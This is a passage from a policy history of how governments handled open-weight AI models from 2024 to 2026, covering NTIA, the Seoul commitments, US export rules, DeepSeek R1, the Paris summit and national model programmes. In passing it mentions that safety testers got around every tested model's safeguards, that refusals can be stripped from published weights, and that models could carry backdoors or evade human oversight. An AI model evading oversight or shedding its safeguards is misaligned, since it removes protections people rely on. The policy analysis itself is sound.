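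Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, proposed a compromise on behalf of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. While the American lead lasted, the government could encourage developers to publish models about as good as China's, or slightly better, and discourage them from publishing the most advanced ones. Chinese developers might then come to depend on American models without having access to the best ones. The policy would have required officials to track both countries' models and often revise the cutoff between the two groups, and it would have worked only while American developers were ahead.

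### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, while NTIA was still working on its report, sixteen developers at the Seoul summit agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which bore directly on open weights. Each company would decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, taking advice from its home government where appropriate, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

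The signatories included several companies that publish weights: Meta, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They evidently saw no conflict between the commitments and publishing weights. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Meta's Nick Clegg praised open-source models, and the Institute's head, Najwa Aaraj, restated its commitment to open-sourcing its language models.

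A company can still keep this promise not to deploy after launching a closed model, by withdrawing it, but the promise has little force once a model's weights are published. The developer of an open model therefore has to judge before release what people will do with the weights over the following years, including with fine-tuning methods not yet invented.

The text supports a strict reading of that duty, under which an open-weight developer should test its model with the safeguards removed and compare the result with its threshold. Companies must consider how well their safeguards would work against "foreseeable use and misuse", and it is foreseeable that someone will remove the refusals from a published model. The commitments don't state this requirement explicitly, though, and like the G7's Hiroshima code they call for security only around "unreleased" weights.

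The commitments also have a large gap because they apply only to frontier models, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments defined as matching or exceeding the most advanced models. Most open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so a developer could publish a model some months behind the frontier and argue that the commitments don't cover it. This argument is weak if the only earlier models with the same abilities were closed and had working safeguards.

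Each company also sets its own threshold, so one could publish a model while another held back an equally dangerous one, and both would be keeping their word. At the end of the summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Several signatories published the safety frameworks they had promised, and the testing organisation METR lists Meta's in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

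### The export rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights. They were part of a larger rule on advanced chips, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau feared that stronger models would help hostile states and terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

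The controls covered closed models whose training took 10^26 operations or more, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explained that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total. Sending the weights to any foreign country required a licence unless an exception applied. The government would normally approve licences for 18 allies and partners and refuse them for everyone else. One exception let companies based in the United States or those 18 places keep weights in most other countries if they met strict security conditions.

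*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, lists the favoured partners, which included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members. India was not on the list, and neither were Poland and the Philippines, which NTIA had singled out six months earlier as supportive of open models. A Polish company, for example, could download any published American model, but the US government would presumptively refuse an application to send it the weights of a controlled closed model.

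The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of weights. This was partly because American export law generally does not cover software and technology that is already public, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted. The exemption also extended, with some exceptions, to models derived from published ones. BIS also judged, much as NTIA had, that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being.

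BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required approved data-centre operators to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines, vet staff and limit how fast data could leave through any connection, so that a thief could not copy the model out unnoticed. The same conditions exempted "intentional publication", so a company could have guarded a model in this way and then legally posted it online for anyone in the world, including in China.

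The rule also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips covered by American export law. A French developer with a large enough model could have fallen under American controls if it kept the weights secret, but could have avoided them by publishing the weights.

### How the strongest open model set the floor

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if its training exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. The reasoning was that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if they could download a better one.

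For example, three closed models, each trained with more than 10^26 operations, might score 60, 75 and 90 on an agreed capability scale. If the best open model scored 50, the rule would control all three. If a developer then published the weights of a model that scored 80, the rule would control only the strongest closed model, and the other two would be freed without any government action. The developer's location apparently didn't matter, so a Chinese company could have loosened American controls by publishing a strong enough model.

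This is a sound way to avoid pointless controls, and the EU's Code of Practice later made a similar exception. But the floor could only rise, and the rule could not stop a release that raised it too far. The rule also depended on ranking models by power, which is hard when one model is better at biology and another at programming.

The exemption for published weights had little immediate effect. Even Llama 3.1, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, was well under half the American threshold. The exemption would have mattered for later, larger releases.

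On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. The controls on closed weights therefore lapsed before anyone had to follow them, and the US government did not use export law against a particular model until June 2026.

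### Can a government monitor first?

The main objection to NTIA's approach is that a government that waits for proof of harm can do little about the model that caused it. Withers added that new techniques can bring out abilities that nobody knew a published model had. NTIA largely accepted this objection, writing that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

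NTIA proposed watching closed models, because new abilities usually appear there first and reach open models months or years later. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". If testers find that a closed model can walk a novice through making a pathogen, the government can expect open models to gain the same ability and has until then to act. Although the closed model already has the ability, its developer can still restrict it.

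This is a good answer in principle, but it works only if open models lag behind closed ones by longer than the government takes to react. Withers expected the lag to grow as training became more expensive and developers more secretive. In 2026, however, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at only four to seven months for hacking. NTIA's report alone took nine months from the date of the executive order, and the export rule then gave companies another four months to comply. A government that starts to consider its options when a closed model shows a dangerous ability will probably be too late. It would need agreed thresholds and legal powers beforehand, which NTIA's report did not supply.

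Monitoring also requires staff, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It recommended building that capacity. President Trump repealed the executive order behind this work less than six months after the report appeared. Even a well-staffed agency could miss the dangers of a specialised biology model if no stronger closed model had shown them first, or find that a developer abroad had already released a model with the dangerous ability.

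NTIA's 2024 decision not to recommend restrictions on the models of the day was still well founded. It had found no model that increased the danger of weapons beyond what the internet already made possible, and a ban would have harmed research and competition. Its assumption that the government would be ready when stronger models came was weaker.

NTIA's proposal to test some open models before release answers the objection more directly, because it produces evidence about the model itself while the developer can still hold it back. Testers could remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model as an attacker would, and compare the result with what was already public. They would still miss some abilities that later techniques bring out. NTIA did not say who would have the authority to stop a release if a model failed.

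## 2025: DeepSeek, the Paris summit and the American turn to promoting open models

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and a week after the Biden administration issued its export rule. Until then, the American debate had mostly been about whether American developers should publish the weights of powerful models. Once anyone could download a Chinese model close to the frontier, governments also had to consider whose models the rest of the world would build on. At a summit in Paris in February, sixty countries signed a statement endorsing AI that was both open and safe, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. By July the US government was promoting American open models as a strategic asset while planning more tests of frontier models for national-security risks.

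### What DeepSeek's release changed

Two months before R1, Washington still worried mainly about China using American weights. Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by backing the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could effectively have stopped American developers from publishing weights. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) argued that lawmakers should instead ask whether the world ought to rely on American models or on China's increasingly capable open ones.

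R1 made that question urgent. Its ability and efficiency shocked investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock-market history. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), explained that users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better. R1's licence also helped. DeepSeek had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, but it released R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use.

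The release of R1 weakened the case for restricting American weights, because no American law could remove the model from anyone's computer. It also lowered the marginal risk of an American company publishing a model about as capable as R1, since that model would add little to what people could already download. DeepSeek was not one of the sixteen companies that had signed the voluntary Seoul commitments, so other governments could not hold it even to those.

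The marginal risk argument only justifies publishing models about as capable as those already available. But a country that wants the world to build on its models needs to publish better ones than its rivals. A government seeking that influence therefore has a reason to welcome the releases that add the most risk.

Figures from the following months suggest that the competition was real. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned or derivative models on the site were built on Chinese base models, and Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that nobody has complete data, because people can run open models on their own machines. The lead in downloads is too small to mean much,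 but the share of derivative models is better evidence because it shows that developers are choosing to build on Chinese models.

R1's success also pushed other companies to publish their models' weights. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. By 4 December, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the best American open-weight model, on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers. Developers can game such rankings, but gaming alone is unlikely to explain so broad a lead.

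### What sixty countries signed in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. The main result was a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that sixty countries signed, including France, China and India. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the EU and the African Union also signed. The EU's member states had approved the text by written vote four days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records the vote and classes the statement as a non-binding instrument.

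The statement uses the word "open" in several senses. Near the beginning, the signatories put open AI models at the centre of the practical solutions they want, provided that the models comply with each country's own rules. They then call the summit's approach open, referring to who takes part in discussions. "Open" also comes first in a list of qualities that AI should have, along with "inclusive", "transparent", "ethical", "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy". The signatories do not explain what a government should do when an open model is unsafe.

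Safety gets less attention in the Paris summit statement than it did at Bletchley. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there and promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to the reliability of information. They make no new promises about testing frontier models and do not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. They also do not take up the shared risk thresholds that governments promised in Seoul to work on.

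The firmer commitments concern other subjects, including a public-interest AI initiative, an observatory to study AI's energy use and a network to study its effects on jobs. The proviso about national rules lets each government decide how to treat open models, so a signatory could either subsidise or restrict the publication of weights.

This vagueness made it easy for governments with very different aims to sign the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that Europe would "embrace the power of open source", while President Macron defended the need for regulation. According to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), China also promoted open-source AI, arguing that accessibility would spread the benefits worldwide. Wider use of open models would also help Chinese developers.

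### Two refusals

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a better answer to the "harder questions" about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation in a July letter to another member of the House of Lords. She added that the United Kingdom had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and that the government still intended to legislate on AI.

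The United States gave no official reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported that the Americans had raised concerns about the wording, reportedly including "sustainable and inclusive AI". The best evidence of their thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* opens with him telling delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said, as quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

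The British explanation fits the text, which contains very little about national security. Critics were still unconvinced. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, struggled to find anything in the statement that the government could disagree with. Downing Street denied following the Americans. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. That would have appealed to the government too, whether or not it was the real reason.

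Britain and the United States disagreed with the signatories about what governments should promise each other on AI, but neither publicly objected to open models. They probably had opposite reasons. Britain complained that the statement said too little about security, while the United States seems to have disliked its social and environmental aims. Stronger safety commitments might have satisfied Britain, but they would probably have made the statement even less acceptable to the United States.

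Vance was more direct about foreign suppliers, arguing, according to DW, that accepting cheap technology from authoritarian governments "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that seeks to seize the nation's information infrastructure. That concern is plausible for DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to servers in China, but it applies less well to a copy of R1 running on a company's own machines. A downloaded model could still contain hidden flaws or political censorship, and a company that builds on it may come to rely on its developer for better versions.

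### Current AI

The most concrete support for openness at the summit was Current AI, a non-profit fund for public-interest AI. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million from the French government, Google, Salesforce and several foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. The fund's nine country partners included Germany, Finland, Switzerland, Kenya and Nigeria, but not the United States or the United Kingdom. The heads of Mistral and Hugging Face also supported it.

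Current AI set out to widen access to data in fields such as health care and education, pay for open-source tools, and develop ways to audit AI and measure its effects. Most of this work raises few of the safety problems of publishing frontier weights. For example, medical data in a neglected language can make a model more useful to people who speak it without giving anyone a new way to carry out cyberattacks, although patients' privacy needs protection. Auditing tools can also make open models safer.

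The fund is too small to offer a public alternative to frontier models, since its initial sum might pay to train only one or two of them. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July 2026 that commitments had passed $400 million, including €100 million from France, and that the fund hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The fund had only just started spending almost a year and a half after its launch.

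### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In his remarks at the Munich Security Conference, he cited DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI could advance and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". On 3 June the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

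| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks it examines | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of human control | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, hidden behaviour in adversaries' models |
| Left out | Bias and freedom of speech (explicitly) | Loss of human control (not mentioned) |
| New work | A criminal misuse team with the interior ministry | Comparing American and adversaries' AI; opposing foreign regulation of American technology |
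| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The British changes were modest. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. AI Now (2025), a research institute that often criticises large technology companies, was more worried about a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw this as a turn towards military uses of frontier models, which have security weaknesses of their own.

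The institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission by downloading it. But by then everyone else can download it too, so the institute can warn the government but cannot prevent the release. Kyle said the results could not be discussed publicly, although the institute would share them with allies. This may protect sensitive findings, but it also means that a hospital choosing between two open models cannot use the results. Kyle also reported that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it had tested.

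The American mandate changed more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the voluntary agreements under which companies let the government test their models, but it directed CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This focus could keep staff from spending time on speculative dangers, but for open models it has the same weakness as NTIA's approach of monitoring first. CAISI also had to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and its evaluation of DeepSeek followed in September.

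### The American AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published a plan for American leadership in AI, archived in Georgetown University's AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). One section is about encouraging open-source and open-weight models, and the administration cited their benefits for independence, privacy and research.

The administration added that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that the United States needed leading open models "founded on American values". AEI, a Washington think tank, called this support for open models one of the plan's most striking departures from Biden's policy. It thought the change especially important for poorer countries, where most people would probably get access to AI through open models. The plan changed the government's aims more than it changed what developers were allowed to do. NTIA,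 which had proposed under Biden to monitor open models, was now to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

Most of the other measures would make computing power easier to get. Anyone who wants a lot of it often has to sign a long contract with a large cloud provider, which most academics and many startups can't afford. The administration wanted markets where they could buy it for immediate use or fix a price for later, as buyers of oil or wheat do. It also planned to expand a national programme that gives researchers access to computers, models and data. None of this paid directly for anyone to train a leading open model. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* observed that startups using open models were mostly building on Qwen, so the administration was trying to win back developers who had already chosen it.

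The administration expected the most powerful models to pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because American models were ahead, it reasoned that adversaries would probably soon have models with the same dangers. It assigned CAISI to test frontier models in partnership with their developers and to examine adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. It also wanted research into how models work, how to control them and how to make them resist attack.

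### Does the plan reconcile openness and safety?

The plan contains no rule tying the decision to publish a model to the test results, and whether and how to release it is "fundamentally up to the developer". Companies do not have to submit models before publishing them. If CAISI found that an unreleased open model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it could tell the company and other agencies, but the plan gives it no power to delay publication.

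A better case for the plan is that some of its safety measures work whether a model is open or closed. Someone who uses a downloaded model to design a dangerous virus may still need to order synthetic DNA, and the supplier can stop that order without anyone monitoring the model. The administration proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen the sequences they make and verify their customers. It wanted to enforce these checks rather than rely on suppliers' assurances, and it wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. But the requirement would not cover institutions without federal funding, and the administration acknowledged that allies would have to adopt similar rules.

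Hacking is harder to stop this way because an attacker with a capable model and an internet connection may not need to buy anything else. To counter it, the administration proposed more sharing of information about threats and software flaws, and wider use of AI by defenders. These measures are useful, but they depend on defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers find them.

The inconsistency is clearer in the plan's foreign policy. The administration wanted to keep adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but it also wanted American models that anyone in the world could download. NTIA had already noted this tension, which matters little when the American model is no better than Chinese ones, but more when it is good enough to win back the developers who use Qwen.

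The plan therefore mostly lists promotion and testing side by side. The DNA checks come closest to reconciling them. For other dangers, the administration relied on developers to hold back a model that tested badly, even though it was also encouraging them to publish their models to compete with China.

### Was safety abandoned or narrowed?

Observers disagreed about whether governments had given up on AI safety. In *Safety secure innovation* (2025), written at Harvard the day after the American institute was renamed, Carvao described a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. A month later, in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (2025), Carvao saw a deeper turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competitiveness. By contrast, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from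 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name.

The record of the two institutes mostly supports the view that governments narrowed safety to security. Both kept testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, the dangers that matter most when a developer publishes weights. The British institute also kept loss of human control in its remit, and the American plan funded research on controlling AI even though CAISI's mandate did not mention it. But the British institute would no longer consider bias, and the American plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risk.

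The charge that governments abandoned safety is more convincing when applied to the promises they made to each other. The United States had helped to write the Bletchley and Hiroshima texts, but in 2025 it refused to sign even the mild Paris statement. In its plan, it criticised international bodies, including the G7 and the OECD, for "vague 'codes of conduct'" and burdensome rules, and promised to argue for approaches that favoured innovation.

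The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect ten days after the American plan appeared. The EU thus began to require by law what the US federal government left to developers' judgement.

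## 2025 to 2026: national open models and the safety conditions attached to them

On 4 August 2025, two days after the EU's duties for new general-purpose models took effect, South Korea chose five teams to build national AI models with public support. Other governments also backed open models, mainly to make their companies and public services less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. The support often came with conditions on how open a model had to be and, in South Korea, on where its weights came from. Conditions on dangerous capabilities were much rarer, and governments mostly left those risks to general AI laws or to safety institutes with separate budgets.

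### South Korea's competition

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT gave specialised chips (GPUs) and other help to five teams in its national AI foundation model programme, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two were left. According to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025), all five had proposed open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially. Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) put the programme's cost at about 200 billion won (roughly $150 million).

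The strictest condition concerned originality. Digital Today reported that fine-tuning a foreign model was not enough. Teams had to start with newly initialised weights, which contain nothing learned by an earlier model. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, which had used open-source encoders, the components that turn video and sound into numbers a language model can process. The licences were not the problem, but the ministry ruled that Naver had not met the requirement to train with new weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* described a wider dispute over whether a model with Chinese components could count as sovereign.

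The originality rule affects safety in two ways. A team that trains a model from scratch can leave dangerous biological material out of the data, and it avoids any flaws hidden in somebody else's weights. But it also has to do its own testing and build its own safeguards, work that a company such as Meta would already have done for a published model.

The contest gave teams only a weak incentive to do that work. In the second stage, which ended in August 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25. Safety was not a separate category, although LG AI Research earned credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that user scores had the most influence on who advanced. Motif Technologies, which had joined after the first round, was eliminated despite scoring highest of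 the four on an international index of model capability.

### Who tests the Korean models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Its implementing decree limits these duties to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

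The competition's finalists would probably stay below that line. The ministry planned to give each of them 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The most computing they could do with those chips is roughly:

operations ≈ GPUs × useful operations per GPU per second × seconds

If each GPU performs 10^15 useful operations per second, a round figure for a recent chip, 1,000 of them running all year perform about 3.2 × 10^25 operations. That is a third of the Korean threshold but three times the European one. A finalist that used all 1,000 GPUs for four months to train a single model would exceed the EU threshold. If the company then put the weights online, EU law could require it to assess the systemic risks of a Korean national model, even though Korean law did not.

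South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, whose *AI Safety Assessment* lists risks including help with chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. In December 2025 the government published its first safety evaluation of a domestic model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that it scored better than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks. Both of those models were already old by then.

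By August 2026 the institute had tested 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for officials to receive and inspect a model in advance. This matters most for open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The ministry replied that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models. Published evaluations help a hospital or company choose a model, but they do not stop a dangerous release.

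### A second, much larger Korean project

The competition's original target was about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). By August 2026, that would have required a score above 57 on the capability index. Motif had 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus had 63.

The government decided to keep the competition but add a frontier project, due to start in March 2027. It earmarked 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for the project, more than twenty times what it had reportedly spent on the competition. Private investors would have to match that amount. The state would buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public could receive part of any profits. Of the total, 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and the rest on training data.

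Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the National Assembly that the country needed the project partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. Park (2026) reported in July, in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, that fears of losing access to foreign models had already sped up the government's plans. But Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, said competing equally with the richest American companies was unrealistic and aimed for a model about as good as China's best open ones, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*.

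Anyone can already download those Chinese models for free, so South Korea would be paying mainly for control over the training and for people who could build the next model. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University questioned whether the country also needed the older programme, since companies and public bodies would probably prefer the frontier model once they had it. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to define its goal first, because the frontier will be different next year.

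The project also makes it harder to combine openness with safety. The ministry says the project will serve national security, and Ryu called the model a strategic asset. But a model good enough at finding software flaws to defend Korean networks would also help attackers anywhere if the developer published its weights. In October 2026 the ministry had still not chosen a developer or decided how to choose one. The state could have a say in the release as a shareholder, and it would be sensible to agree on that before investing. The Basic Act's duties would probably apply too, since 10,000 GPUs running at the speed assumed above would reach 10^26 operations in less than four months.

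### Switzerland, India and Japan

Switzerland's Apertus is among the most open national models. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it on a public supercomputer and released the weights, code and training data under open terms. Because Apertus falls below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, EU law does not require its developers to test whether it could help someone make a weapon.

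In this case, openness partly makes up for the missing duty because outside researchers can search the training data for dangerous material, which they cannot do with most open-weight models.

India's BharatGen was also built from scratch and has open weights. Consensus Drift lists Japan and India, together with Germany and South Korea, among the countries trying to build near-frontier models from scratch. By the end of 2025, neither Japan nor India had made testing compulsory, so developers in both countries could choose how much to test a national model before publishing it. Japan passed an AI law that year without penalties, and India issued voluntary guidelines.

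### Britain and Canada

The British government has done more to support people who build with open models than to produce a national one. In June 2026 it announced an Open-Source AI Builder Fund for the best projects from a weekend event for developers. The UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) valued the computing on offer at just over £500,000. This is 160,000 GPU-hours, about as much as one Korean finalist would use in a week. The announcement set no safety conditions. That seems reasonable for a winning tool that finds the nearest library, but less so for one that drafts letters to patients on hospital waiting lists, where privacy and accuracy matter.

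Far more money goes to British AI companies whether or not they publish anything. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes Sovereign AI, a £500 million programme that invests in such companies. Companies in its portfolio can receive up to a million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The programme also offers grants of £1 million to £9 million for shared datasets and automated laboratories.

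Britain funds safety research separately through its AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which supports work on making advanced AI behave as its developers intend. Total funding had passed £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Canada's safety institute contributed $1 million (Government of Canada, 2025), while the Canadian government also backed the AI company Cohere.

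Britain is funding safety research as well as promoting openness, and the Alignment Project is worth more than fifty times as much as the Builder Fund. The weakness is that the work on openness and the safety research are hardly connected. One exception is a Sovereign AI purchasing challenge for tools that help security officers decide whether an AI agent is safe to use. Bidders whose tools build on open-source frameworks have an advantage, because the buyers want many organisations to adopt the result.

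### The European strategy

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission adopted its open source strategy, which it had first called the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy. The Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) presents open source mainly as a way out of dependence on foreign technology, noting that the EU spends €264 billion a year on mostly American proprietary IT products and services. The Commission estimates that the strategy's measures will need about €2 billion from public and private sources over seven years, an average of about 0.1% of that IT spending each year.

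Most of the strategy concerns ordinary software. For AI, the Commission wants to support open-source models "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", but does not specify those safeguards in that passage. The definition of open source comes from software and does not cover weights or training data.

The projects already under way have clearer terms. The EU is paying €20 million of the €38 million cost of OpenEuroLLM, which is meant to cover all 24 official EU languages. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission* (2026), the project must publish its weights, training data, training methods and evaluation measures, and must comply with the AI Act and data protection law. Two other open-model projects, DVPS and ELLIOT, have budgets of €29 million and €25 million.

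During the consultation, the Centre for Future Generations had criticised the direction of this funding in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. It argued that Europe put substantial sums into computing and model training but comparatively little into managing the risks of powerful models, including foreign ones. The Centre called for research on safeguards that survive tampering and on ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models. It also wanted better incident monitoring and more help for businesses that AI-assisted attackers might target.

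The adopted strategy addresses part of this. The Commission plans to fund the upkeep of essential open-source software, list the components Europe depends on most, and support AI that finds and repairs flaws. These measures help defenders whichever model an attacker uses. The Commission will judge progress by fourteen indicators, such as downloads, training places and the number of public bodies using its guidance, but none measures the safety testing of AI models. The closest one counts products assessed under voluntary schemes, one of which checks compliance with EU security rules.

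The AI Act does not require risk assessments of models below its systemic-risk threshold, which are the models that grants of €20 million or €30 million are likely to produce. It also does not fund work on better safeguards for open weights. So although the Commission could fairly reply that safety is a matter for the Act, the Act leaves gaps. Public buyers could fill some of them. The Centre for Future Generations suggested that buyers choosing between equally capable products should prefer the one with a published safety evaluation. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, so even a mild preference could influence developers more than the grants do.

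Others objected that the strategy is too narrow. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) argued that the change of name signalled a retreat from shared data and other public resources, although European developers need data as much as code to build frontier models. In Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*, however, staff at OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open source, called the strategy the Commission's most ambitious commitment to open source so far.

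The Commission names Mistral as a European alternative to closed systems. France has defended the company politically since 2023, when it argued for lighter rules on models like Mistral's. Mistral chooses which of its models to publish and which to keep proprietary. Its safety duties come from the AI Act and the code of practice it signed.

| Programme | Public support | Openness | Safety conditions | Who decides on release |
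|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, competition | About 200 billion won so far | Commercial use by others; weights trained from scratch | No separate safety score; legal duties start at 10^26 operations | The companies, under the policies they proposed |
| South Korea, frontier project | 4.7 trillion won planned | Unsettled in October 2026 | Basic Act duties likely | Unsettled in October 2026 |
| Switzerland, Apertus | Public universities and supercomputer | Weights, code and training data | No severe-risk testing required by the EU | The universities |
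| EU, OpenEuroLLM | €20 million of €38 million | Weights, data, methods and evaluation measures | Compliance with the AI Act and data protection law | The project, which is committed to openness |
| France, Mistral | Political backing | Some models open | AI Act and code of practice | Mistral |
| India, BharatGen | Government backing | Open weights | Voluntary national guidelines | The project |
| Japan | Backing for models built from scratch | Varies by project | National law without penalties | The developers |
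| United Kingdom, Builder Fund | 160,000 GPU-hours | Open-source tools | None announced; separate safety research | The project teams |
| Canada | Backing for Cohere | Left to the company | Separate safety research | Cohere |

### Whose weights the national models use

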